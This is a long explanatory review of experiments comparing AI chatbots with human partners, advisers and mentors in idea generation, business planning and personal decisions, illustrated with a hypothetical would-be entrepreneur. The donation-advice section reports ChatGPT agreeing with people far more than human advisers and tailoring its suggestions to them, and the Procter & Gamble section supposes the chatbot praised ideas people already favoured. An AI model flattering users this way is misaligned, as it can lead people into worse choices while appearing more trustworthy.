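The proposals written with AI were also more similar in content, as in most of the experiments on idea diversity. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention this only in an endnote and leave open whether it would harm the company.

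### Choosing among five ideas

Pairs without AI did best only at choosing which idea to develop. They developed the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time, while AI users, whether alone or in pairs, did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random would give 20%. Both rates are good compared with those of the groups that Rietzschel and colleagues studied, which chose hardly better than chance.

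A rough calculation shows what this difference is worth. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of five will average 1.16 SD above the mean, and the other four will average 0.29 SD below it. Suppose people who miss the best idea pick one of the others at random. With a selection accuracy of p, the chosen idea will on average be

1.16p − 0.29(1 − p)

Measured in standard deviations (SD) of one person's own ideas, the chosen idea would average 0.44 SD above the mean if people picked the best idea 50% of the time, and 0.25 SD above it if they did so 37% of the time. People who chose as well as the unaided pairs would therefore gain about another 0.19 SD. The true gain is probably smaller, because people who miss the best idea are likely to pick the second best more often than the worst.

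AI users still ended up developing better ideas than people without AI, because their five ideas were better to begin with.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer possible explanations for the weaker choices. The chatbot may have praised whichever idea people already favoured, where a colleague would have objected. People may also have understood the AI's ideas less well than their own, which would make the two harder to compare. The trial did not test either explanation, and participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose.

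Another possibility is that the AI's best ideas were closer together in quality. The gap between the best and worst idea was similar in all groups, but the gap between the best and second best may still have differed. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce a difference of 13 percentage points. But selection was not one of the main questions the researchers announced in advance, so another trial should confirm this result before anyone relies on it.

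### Mood and expected ranking

People usually enjoy working with others, and they did in this trial too. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose more during the task in the other three groups than among people working alone without AI, by 0.27 SD for pairs without AI, 0.46 SD for individuals with AI and 0.64 SD for pairs with AI. Anxiety and frustration were about 0.23 SD lower in both AI groups.

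Novelty may explain some of this, since participants had signed up for the day partly to learn about AI. A pleasant session is also not necessarily productive. The researchers point out that disagreement between colleagues can be unpleasant and still lead to better ideas.

AI users were also less confident in their proposals. They were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, even though AI users' proposals were better on average. In the Nvidia experiment, by contrast, managers seemed to grow more confident after consulting ChatGPT and less confident after talking to peers.

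The question may explain this, because participants did not know that there were different groups. AI users may have assumed that everybody had the same chatbot and so had no reason to expect to stand out. Individuals with AI were also not far wrong, since only 7.7% of their proposals reached the top 10%, not significantly more than the 5.8% for people working alone without AI. AI improved the typical proposal, but only pairs with AI clearly produced more top-10% proposals than people working alone without AI.

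The trial covered one company on one day. Most partners hardly knew each other, so a longtime colleague might do better. Participants also had little experience with AI, and practice might have improved their results. Nobody yet knows whether the better-rated proposals made better products. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research, and one researcher had earlier been a paid consultant to the company, though the researchers say they worked independently.

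An earlier experiment fits these results fairly well. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), teams with AI produced solutions 2 to 4 percentage points better than those of teams without it. Individuals with AI matched teams without AI once the researchers adjusted for time spent on the task.

### Human pairs at Penn State

A newer experiment seems to favour the human partner. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner* (2026), Lai, Beaty and colleagues at Penn State randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). The partners took turns listing unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and writing a short story.

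In McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), Beaty says that the pairs with GPT-4o came up with about 12 uses per object, and the human pairs about 10. GPT-4o's ideas were also longer, at about 13 words compared with three. The pairs with GPT-4o seemed more original until the researchers adjusted for length.

The human pairs' ideas differed more from one another than those of people working with GPT-4o, even when the researchers compared only what each person had contributed. The gap grew as the pairs went on. Beaty and Lai suggest that people draw on their own odd experiences, and that those working with GPT-4o may have put in less effort.

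The researchers conclude that working with AI harmed people's own ideas compared with working with another person. But nobody in the study worked alone, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o left people worse off than they would have been by themselves. Human partners may have helped people come up with more new ideas, and GPT-4o may have made no difference.

A similar experiment in Germany, with 202 students, also favoured human pairs. According to PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*, the students worked with another person, Google or ChatGPT on tasks such as imagining a world without food. BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows* reports the result in its title. The human advantage may not hold for every kind of problem, since PsyPost's title mentions only one task.

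### Why a chatbot looks better in one experiment than in the other

The model is probably not the reason, since both the Penn State experiment and the last of the Procter & Gamble workshops used GPT-4o.

The tasks differ much more. Anyone can think of a use for a brick, so GPT-4o had no special knowledge to offer, while a second person had different memories to draw on. A proposal for a new razor has to work technically and also appeal to shoppers. A research specialist working alone knew only the technical side, and the chatbot could supply some of the missing knowledge about shoppers. This would also explain why specialists' proposals became more balanced.

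The researchers also measured different things. At Procter & Gamble, experts judged the quality of one finished proposal, and a useful extra paragraph could legitimately raise its score. At Penn State, the main result concerned how much the ideas in a set differed. The two experiments agree on diversity, since the Procter & Gamble proposals also became more alike with AI.

The rules for working together may have mattered too. At Penn State, partners had to take turns, so each contributed about the same amount. At Procter & Gamble, people could give the chatbot as much work as they liked and keep whatever was good. If AI is mainly useful for drafting and filling in detail, taking turns at three-word ideas makes little use of that strength.

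The two experiments don't contradict each other, and Ana's plan has something in common with both tasks. If she wants unusual business ideas, an evening with a friend who knows different people and places could give her a wider range. But to write a costed plan that covers insurance, pricing and advertising, she probably needs knowledge that neither of them has.

*AI and jobs* describes an experiment by Ju and Aral (2025) in which people designed online advertisements with either a human partner or an AI. The pairs with AI made 60% to 73% more advertisements, but when the researchers ran them in public, people clicked on both groups' advertisements at about the same rate.

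### Talking a decision over with a stranger

People also ask for advice on choices that have no correct answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest did not discuss it. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

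| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another person | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Advisers who affirmed what the person was doing | 87% | 47% | – |
| Words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |
| Advisers who suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

People rated ChatGPT as more rational, more convincing and much more trustworthy (by 0.92 SD) than the human advisers. They noticed it agreed with them more, but this did not seem to bother them. With both kinds of adviser, people who saw more agreement also found the adviser less manipulative. ChatGPT gave more facts about the charity and more often explained its recommendation. There was almost no open disagreement in either group.

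The average donations did not differ significantly, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People who talked to ChatGPT gave £4.60 less on average than people who talked to nobody, and the uncertainty ranges from about £10 less to about £1 more.

Equal averages could also hide a widening gap between people with opposite leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann tested for such a gap. If a chatbot moves one person from £10 to £5 and another from £50 to £55, the average stays at £30. Maier and colleagues compared average donations, with and without an adjustment for each person's initial preference. Their result therefore shows that ChatGPT did not make people much more or less generous on average, but its agreement could still have had an effect.

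ChatGPT also gave different advice in conversation. When the researchers asked it directly how much to give, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts. When talking with people, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. The researchers think it adjusted to the person it was talking to. Many tests ask a chatbot a question only once, so they may be a poor guide to the advice it gives over a whole conversation.

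The researchers truthfully told everyone whether they would talk to a person or a chatbot. Even so, 36% of those with a human adviser thought they had been talking to an AI. Human advisers had similar doubts about the people they were advising. The main results were the same when the researchers counted only conversations in which people believed their partner was human.

These advisers were strangers recruited online, who wrote about 65 words each and had little reason to care. A friend can take into account that Ana hates working outdoors in winter, which neither a stranger nor a chatbot would know. The experiment is therefore better evidence about quick advice from strangers than about advice from friends. It also can't show whose advice was better, because there is no right amount to give.

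### When experts judge the advice

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' answers with the best answers from a large crowd. They took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and collected two human replies to each, the one with the most votes and another popular one. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also answered every post. The judges were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, fitness trainers and counsellors, and they did not know who had written each reply.

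The judges rated both models' replies above the top-voted human ones for effectiveness, clarity and fit to the person's situation. The models' lead grew when judges had to imagine someone following the advice for several months. The older GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on most measures, so a model that does better on general tests does not necessarily give better advice.

Forum users wrote the human advice in this study and the experts only judged the advice, so the result does not show that the chatbot outperformed experts. The researchers also say that their judges may not technically be experts, and the judges could not know whether any of the advice worked.

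Length could explain part of the result. In a follow-up with 25 of the posts and 49 judges, the top-voted human replies averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's averaged 191. When an LLM revised the human replies on its own, they grew to 317 words, and judges ranked them best overall. When the LLM made only changes that the earlier judges had asked for, the replies stayed at about 120 words and came last. The judges may have valued the extra content in the longer replies or just been impressed by their thoroughness.

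### Feedback from teachers and reviewers

There seems to be no published randomised trial testing whether a chatbot can replace an experienced mentor in giving feedback on business plans. Researchers would have to give some people a mentor's feedback and others a chatbot's, then compare what they do with it. The closest evidence comes from universities.

In *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education*, Grion, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 47 groups of trainee teachers in Italy plan a teaching project. The groups were randomly assigned to get feedback from o4-mini (an OpenAI model), DeepSeek R1 (a Chinese model), or two of their instructors working together. They then revised their plans, and the same two instructors marked both versions out of 30. Neither the groups nor the instructors knew which source each group's feedback had come from.

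| Source of feedback | Groups | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 16 | 22.7 | 27.4 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 23.8 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16 | 24.9 | 28.0 |

The differences between the final scores could be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than one point would not matter in practice, and the difference between o4-mini and the instructors met that standard. DeepSeek R1 was clearly no more than one point worse than the instructors, but it could have been more than one point better.

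These results are less reassuring than they look. After revising, 91% of the groups scored 27 or more, so even excellent feedback could not have raised most scores much further. The groups with instructors improved the most, by 4.8 points compared with 3.9 and 3.1 for the other groups, but they had also started lowest. The estimated difference in improvement between instructors and o4-mini ranges from 4.5 points in favor of one to 5 points in favor of the other. No group revised its plan without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from making a second attempt.

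The researchers also helped the chatbots by giving them the course readings and the marking criteria, which students and instructors had worked out together. Ana has no such criteria. Customers will decide whether her van is a good idea, and much of an experienced adviser's value comes from knowing what customers have wanted in the past.

Wider evidence from education points the same way but is just as inconclusive. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments on students' work. Claire Labs' *How does AI compare to human feedback?* reproduces its summary, which covers 41 studies and 4,813 students. The average difference in performance was 0.25 SD, apparently in favour of AI, with a range from −0.11 to 0.60, so AI feedback could be slightly worse than a person's or a good deal better.

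Research proposals are closer to plans, since someone has to carry them out. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, had 35 student teams write a one-page proposal for research on AI and revise it a week later. Some teams worked with AI and others without it. On a five-point scale, human reviewers scored the proposals written with AI just 0.04 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Revision helped both kinds of team, by 0.18 points on average. But the two kinds of team worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect.

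The researchers also had LLMs review the proposals. GPT-4.1 scored the proposals written with AI 0.18 points higher than the others, a preference the human reviewers did not clearly share. It agreed with the reviewers as a group on the best proposal for 55% of the questions, compared with 70% for individual reviewers. The 70% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because each reviewer's own ranking seems to have counted towards the group's. Even so, the results give Ana another reason not to rely on a chatbot's grade for a plan she wrote with one.

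AAAI, a large AI conference, tested AI reviews of research papers alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones. But 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Authors were about evenly split on whether it had raised important points that the human reviewers missed. These are opinions, some from authors whose papers had just been rejected, but they suggest that a thorough review can still miss the most important points.

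An expert can also use AI. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 354 students. The people giving feedback on the students' essays either worked unaided or saw suggestions from an AI, which they could use, edit or ignore. Students revised their work better when the AI had helped with the feedback. If the same holds for business advice, Ana might do well to pay an adviser who uses a chatbot, but nobody seems to have tested this.

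Researchers studying business plans have mostly compared AI with no AI. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI system called Vantage scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for those who did not. The comparison included only 52 students, with 16 in the control group, and the difference was barely statistically significant. No students practised with a human mentor, so the study can't show whether a mentor would have helped more.

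A trial in Uganda has a similar gap. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes an LLM meant to act as a substitute mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. Half of the entrepreneurs get the LLM and the other half are a control group. Adding a third group with experienced human mentors would be expensive, but it would answer Ana's question about whether she can save the adviser's fee.

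## Do plans made with AI advice work out better in practice?

Two field trials have followed people for weeks after they got advice from a chatbot, and neither found a benefit on average. Small businesses in Kenya earned about the same with an AI adviser as without one, though this average seems to combine gains for some owners with losses for others. People in the UK who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot felt no better weeks later than people who had chatted about a hobby. Both trials used OpenAI models that are now old.

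### Why a good rating can mislead

Suppose Ana plans to park her van outside the railway station every morning. A rater can see that commuters pass through the station, but doesn't know that the station charges $400 a month for a parking space. With that fee, she would need 64 repairs a month instead of 50. The rater also doesn't know that Ana is slow at repairing electric bicycles, which half of those commuters ride. The investors who scored GPT-3.5's business plans and the experts who scored the Procter & Gamble proposals lacked this kind of information too, because nobody had yet tried to carry out what they were judging.

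Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested how much this matters in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, using research ideas instead of business plans. The ideas were for new ways of prompting LLMs and came from an earlier study. Experts had proposed some of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had generated the rest without a human partner. The researchers randomly assigned one idea each to 43 people with research experience, 19 from experts and 24 from the AI. The participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote short papers on the results. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

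| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the experts' on all four measures before they were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores clearly fell more than the experts' did. Whether they ended up worse is less clear, because none of the final differences is statistically significant when each project counts once. Most become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

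Before the experiments, reviewers often had to assume that an idea would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Afterwards, they could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, needed a lot of computing power, or had not been tested against a strong alternative.

The loss of human studies explains a small part of the fall. One AI idea was exciting partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The person carrying it out replaced the speakers with an LLM to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the project for lacking human judges. Six of the AI's ideas lost a human study this way, and none of the experts' ideas did. But when the researchers left those six out, the AI's ideas still fell significantly further than the experts'.

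People carrying out the experts' ideas worked about 20% longer (113 hours against 94), which may have helped those projects, although reviewers rated the computer code equally good in both groups. The rules also forbade changing the core of an idea. Ana could move the van if the station proved too expensive, so a plan's weaknesses may harm her less than they harmed these projects. A researcher working with the AI might also have removed the unaffordable studies at the start. The experiment is a good reason to distrust high ratings for untested AI ideas, but it is weaker evidence about plans that a person and a chatbot develop together.

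### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured outcomes at real businesses. They recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The owners ran farms, food stalls, clothes shops, internet cafés and other small businesses. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits mostly ranged from about $15 to $340.

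In August 2023, the researchers randomly gave about half of the owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. They had spent months adapting its instructions to Kenya. For example, it would suggest relatives and informal savings groups, instead of venture capital, to an owner who needed money. The assistant answered each business question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one. The researchers warned owners that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow.

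The other owners got links to standard business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research suggests people seldom read such guides, and only one owner in the trial mentioned them when describing changes to their business, so the trial in effect compares an AI adviser with almost no advice. The guides gave both groups a reason to think the researchers were trying to help them, which makes it less likely that only the AI group would report better figures to please the researchers.

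Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profit in four surveys, and 97% completed all four. The researchers combined the weekly and monthly figures into one score and estimated that the assistant raised it by 0.05 standard deviations on average. The uncertainty range was −0.06 to 0.16, so the true average effect could be zero. Monthly revenue after the start of the trial averaged 7% more in the AI group than in the other group, but weekly revenue averaged 2% less, according to the appendix by Otis and colleagues.

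The range is too wide to rule out a useful benefit. In an early version of the paper, Otis and colleagues put the average estimate at 3.2% to 4.4% of revenue and profit, roughly a third of what training programmes with human teachers achieve. An effect of that size would be worth about $5 to $7 a month to the average owner. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the assistant costs only a few dollars per participant once built, so it could pay for itself in about a month. Confirming such a small effect would take a much larger trial. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of owners, so narrowing it from 0.11 SD on either side to 0.05 would take about five times as many owners, or around 3,100.

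### Gains for strong businesses, losses for weak ones

As planned, the researchers compared owners whose businesses had performed above and below the median before the trial, and the two groups' results moved in opposite directions. The table shows the 2024 estimates and those in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*.

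| Owners | Effect of the assistant in 2024 paper (95% range) | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 SD (−0.06 to 0.16) | No detectable effect |
| Weaker half | −0.09 SD (−0.15 to −0.03) | Nearly 10% worse |
| Stronger half | 0.19 SD (−0.02 to 0.38) | May have gained over 15% |
| Gap between the halves | 0.27 SD (0.06 to 0.48) | Over 0.20 SD |

The loss of 0.09 SD amounts to nearly a tenth of weaker businesses' revenue and profit, because one SD is the same sum of money for every business and weaker businesses earn much less than stronger ones. The loss is also better established than the gain, since the estimated range for the stronger half includes zero.

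This is nearly the reverse of what happens on short creative tasks, where people without expertise gain most from AI. On those tasks, people can often hand in what the AI wrote with few changes, while a business owner has to decide which suggestions to act on and then pay to carry them out.

### Questions, advice or choices?

Otis and colleagues looked for where the two halves began to differ. They had all the messages between owners and the assistant, and both groups had described in surveys what they changed in their businesses.

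| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the assistant, average | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Suggestions received, average | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| Suggestions received, median | 15 | 15 |
| Mentioned discounts or advertising, without AI | 41% | 55% |
| Mentioned discounts or advertising, with AI | 53% | 50% |

Owners in both halves asked very similar questions about customers, money, farming and new business ideas, in messages of similar length. The researchers trained a program to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was in the weaker or the stronger half. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. With the assistant's replies it was right 48% of the time, so the advice seems to have been similar too.

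Owners did use the advice. Words from the assistant's replies were more likely to turn up in an owner's description of changes, even after the researchers accounted for words the owner had used in the question. But the weaker and stronger halves of the owners described different changes. With the assistant, weaker owners became 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising, while stronger owners did not. Stronger owners used about 20% more unusual words, such as "headphones" or "detergent", which the researchers take as a sign that the changes suited the particular business. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to mention the assistant, although nobody had asked about it.

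*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2026) gives examples of how business owners used AI advice. Among the stronger owners, one with an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and one with a car wash brought in a new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers. Weaker owners more often cut prices or bought advertising, which may have cost them more than it brought in. The researchers conclude that the stronger owners had better judgement about which advice to use.

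A simple example shows how this could produce opposite results from the same advice. Suppose the assistant makes ten suggestions, five that would each raise profit by 5% and five that would each lower it by 5%. An owner who acts on three will on average change profit by

3 × (5p − 5(1 − p)) percent

where p is the chance of picking a good suggestion. With p = 0.7, the owner gains 6%. With p = 0.4, the owner loses 3%. Picking at random (p = 0.5) does no harm on average. In this example, owners lose money only if something draws them towards the worse suggestions, perhaps because a discount is easier to arrange than a new product. If most of the suggestions were harmful, picking at random would lose money too.

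This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the table, stronger owners without AI mentioned discounts and advertising more often than weaker owners, so these can't be bad ideas for every business. A busy shop may be able to afford a discount that a quiet one can't. If so, the weaker owners may have chosen no worse than the others, and the same advice may have worked out worse for them. The surveys also recorded what owners wrote about their changes but not how much each change cost or earned.

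The researchers also changed their own explanation. In the early version from February 2024, they suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, such as a shop close to bankruptcy. The evidence for that was borderline, and later versions, which used different methods of text analysis, found no meaningful difference in the questions. The researchers drew two explanations from the same data within a few months, so the finding that results differed deserves more trust than any explanation of why.

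### How far to trust the split

Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a difference by chance. To guard against this, Otis and colleagues announced their analysis in August 2023, before they had any results, and planned only three splits: by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. The splits by gender and ChatGPT use showed no clear difference. The split by performance is still statistically significant after a correction for three comparisons (p = 0.03).

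The tendency of weak businesses to recover and strong ones to slip back, whatever anyone does, can't explain the result either. It should affect owners with and without the assistant equally, and the researchers compared the two groups separately among weaker and stronger owners.

The results still warrant caution. The estimated gap shrank from 0.27 SD in the 2024 paper to "over 0.20" in the published one, though its direction did not change. The results are weakest when the researchers put revenue and profit on a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives more weight to changes at very small businesses. They argue that this scale is unsuitable because it exaggerates differences among figures close to zero. That objection is reasonable, but the finding would be more convincing if it held on both scales.

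Two months is also a short time to judge a change to a business. An owner pays for advertising straight away, but new customers may take longer to come, so some of the weaker owners' losses could be costs that pay off later. The stronger owners' gains could equally have faded once the novelty of a new product wore off.

The split also does not show which trait of stronger owners matters. The trial randomly assigned who got the assistant, but not who had a strong business. Stronger owners may have better judgement, which the trial did not measure directly, but they may also have more savings, a better location or more loyal customers. Any of these could help them profit from advice.

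It is hard to say which half Ana resembles, because she has savings and a skill but no trading record. Everyone in the trial already owned a business, so the results are more relevant to how she runs the repair van than to whether she should leave her job for it. If they apply to her, she should be most careful with suggestions that a chatbot could make to almost any business, such as an opening discount. She would earn $30 a repair after parts, so a $10 discount would raise the number of repairs she needs to break even from 50 to 75 a month.

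### Following advice about health, work and relationships

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 people in the UK were randomly assigned to nine groups and talked for 20 minutes with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. People in eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot gave advice under varying instructions. People in the ninth group talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

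Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. People were least likely to follow advice about careers, but 65% still did. They showed no sign of being more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that an LLM had rated as high-stakes based on how serious, lasting and time-consuming its consequences would be. Most conversations were about fairly minor matters, though, so this is limited evidence about a decision as large as resigning.

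Following the advice did not seem to improve people's lives. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, perhaps because thinking about a problem is unpleasant. This difference had disappeared by the second survey. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, so the averages do not seem to conceal a subgroup who were harmed.

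People who said they had followed the advice reported a larger improvement in well-being than those who hadn't. But the difference was at least as large between people who said they had followed suggestions about their hobbies and those who hadn't. Nobody was randomly assigned to follow advice, so people who were already prepared to make a change may have been more likely both to act on it and to feel better.

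### What people say they did

The 75.6% figure is self-reported. Some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had, and others may have already planned to do what it suggested. If a chatbot tells Ana to talk to other mechanics and she was already going to, she can truthfully say she followed its advice, even though it changed nothing. People may also have followed the advice to different degrees. Someone told to exercise more could say yes after taking one walk or after changing their routine.

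The hobby group provides a baseline for this figure. Its chatbot also made suggestions, and three in five people said they had followed them. Apparently, a large share of people will report following a chatbot's advice on almost any subject. The share was 16 percentage points higher among people who talked about a personal problem.

A chatbot's influence may look smaller when researchers observe a choice directly. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people found ChatGPT-5.5 convincing, but its advice had no detectable effect on how much they gave. This is limited evidence because it comes from one choice about a lottery prize, but it is a reason not to treat the 75.6% as the share of people whose behaviour the chatbot changed.

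People who got advice on a problem had no better well-being afterward than the hobby group, who had a friendly chat with the same model. If researchers had only compared people's well-being before and after the advice, they could have mistaken the effect of any pleasant conversation, or of time passing, for a benefit of the advice. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did.

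Well-being is also an imperfect measure of good advice. Ana may be right to leave her job and still sleep badly for her first few weeks in business, or be right to stay and feel no different. Asking people whether their original problem had improved would have been closer to what they wanted from the chatbot. The researchers did ask whether the advice people followed had made them feel better, and the hobby group's answers were about the same.

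The chatbot in the trial was also safer than an ordinary one because a second model checked its messages and had it rewrite any that looked harmful. Only 0.09% of messages needed rewriting, but without this check they would have reached about 1% of participants.

### Newer field trials

*Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 trial by Kim, Kim and Koning with 515 fast-growing start-ups, found large gains for businesses but did not test a chatbot's advice on a plan. The researchers gave some of the firms information about how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, which encouraged them to look for more ways to use it. Those firms found 44% more uses than the other firms, mainly in product development and strategy. They were also 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high.

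The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Gains concentrated like this can almost double the average without much change for a typical firm. Suppose 90 of 100 start-ups earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $20,000 each. If only the top ten double their revenue, the average rises from $2,900 to $4,900, about 1.7 times as much, although the other 90 firms earn the same as before.

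The gains came from knowing where to use AI, based on information about other companies' experience. As in the Kenyan trial, access to AI was not enough by itself, although the two trials are not fully independent because Koning worked on both. The result does not show that Ana could nearly double her takings by asking a chatbot for advice. A start-up can use AI to write software or handle customer messages, while most of Ana's working day will go on repairing bicycles.

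Other recent research ends before anyone carries out a plan. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*, for example, students who practised with an AI system got better marks for their business plans, but the marks don't show whether the businesses would have made money.

Two trials now under way should give more direct evidence. In the Kampala trial of an LLM mentor, Anderson et al. will measure business performance in several rounds of surveys, but they have not yet reported results. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera et al., 2026) describes a trial that will measure the sales and profits of small unregistered firms, with a final survey in 2027. Those firms get digital business tools along with messages that compare them with others in their industry, partly to correct overconfidence. If they do better, it may be hard to tell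 how much of the improvement came from the AI.

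## Which ways of using a chatbot improve plans?

The assistant in the Kenyan trial answered business questions with lists of suggestions, which may not be the best way to use a chatbot. In two large experiments, people had better ideas when a chatbot rewrote their idea or asked them questions about it, but not when it offered suggestions or just chatted. Chatbots that criticise a plan often make people revise more, but there is little evidence that individuals then make better decisions.

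### Rewriting, suggesting or asking

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people in the UK to find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. They randomly assigned people to work without AI or with one of four versions of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. One version was an ordinary chat. The other three worked as follows. The examples are fictional but follow the researchers' instructions to the model.

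- **Rewriting.** Ana types "bicycle repairs from a van". The chatbot returns a finished idea: "A van that repairs commuters' bicycles outside their offices and texts them when each one is ready." She can edit this or submit it as it is.
- **Suggestions.** The chatbot proposes three variations, such as a van that lends customers a bicycle during the repair. Ana rewrites her idea, using whatever she likes. She then gets three suggestions for making it more practical and revises it again.
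- **Questions.** The chatbot tells Ana that mobile dog groomers often book several customers in one street, and asks how that could inspire a new version of her idea. She answers that she could visit a different office car park each weekday. After another question like this, she picks the best of her three ideas, and the chatbot asks who would pay for it. Ana writes all the ideas herself.

Four people with experience in a car maker's innovation department rated the results for originality and usefulness. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for university students, and 320 students rated the products. This experiment added a version that rewrote ideas in several steps and let people choose between alternatives.

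| Method | Quality against no AI, car features | Quality against no AI, student products | Diversity, car features | Sense of ownership (1–7), car features | Mental effort (0–100), car features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | +0.55 SD | +0.50 SD | 0.31 | 5.0 | 41 |
| Rewriting in steps | – | +0.39 SD | – | – | – |
| Questions | +0.36 SD | +0.49 SD | 0.38 | 5.7 | 60 |
| Suggestions | +0.13 SD | +0.04 SD | 0.33 | 5.2 | 58 |
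| Ordinary chat | +0.02 SD | −0.08 SD | 0.38 | 5.0 | 50 |
| No AI | – | – | 0.34 | 6.1 | 57 |

The results for suggestions and ordinary chat could be due to chance. Rewriting and questions clearly helped, by similar amounts, so the choice between them depends mostly on their drawbacks.

Rewriting took the least effort, but it made people's ideas more alike. The ideas of people who answered questions were more diverse by 0.76 SD in the first experiment and 0.39 SD in the second. These people also felt more strongly that the idea was their own, though less strongly than people who had no AI. Answering questions took much more effort than rewriting, but hardly more than working alone.

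Maier and colleagues argue that people need a sense of ownership to see an idea through. But if Ana feels that the van is entirely her own idea, she may find it harder to give up.

The researchers read 20 conversations for each method to see what people had contributed. With rewriting, 90% of people accepted the chatbot's version without adding anything. With suggestions, 80% added nothing or only details that the chatbot had already supplied. Everyone in the question group added something substantial. One person's initial idea was to use car cameras for video calls. The chatbot mentioned that the cameras also work in low light, and the person turned the idea into a security system.

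In the question method, people received a fact or a comparison, wrote two more ideas, chose one and then developed it. Any of these steps could explain the method's success. No group did the same exercise with questions on paper, so the experiments can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

Higher quality ratings did not always come with more interest in buying the product. In the second experiment, raters also rated how likely they would be to buy each product on a seven-point scale. The average was 2.51 for questions, 2.50 for rewriting in steps, and 2.34 without AI. It was only 2.24 for simple rewriting, even though raters had scored those ideas well for quality. These differences are small, and the researchers treated the comparison as exploratory, but it is a reason not to judge a plan by how good the rewritten version sounds.

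The result for ordinary chat is also surprising, because the meta-analyses found that people usually gain from working with AI. Maier and colleagues suggest that people need some practice at prompting before a chatbot helps them much with a complex task. If so, Ana may do better to explicitly ask the chatbot for questions than to just type in her idea.

### Feedback on a plan of action

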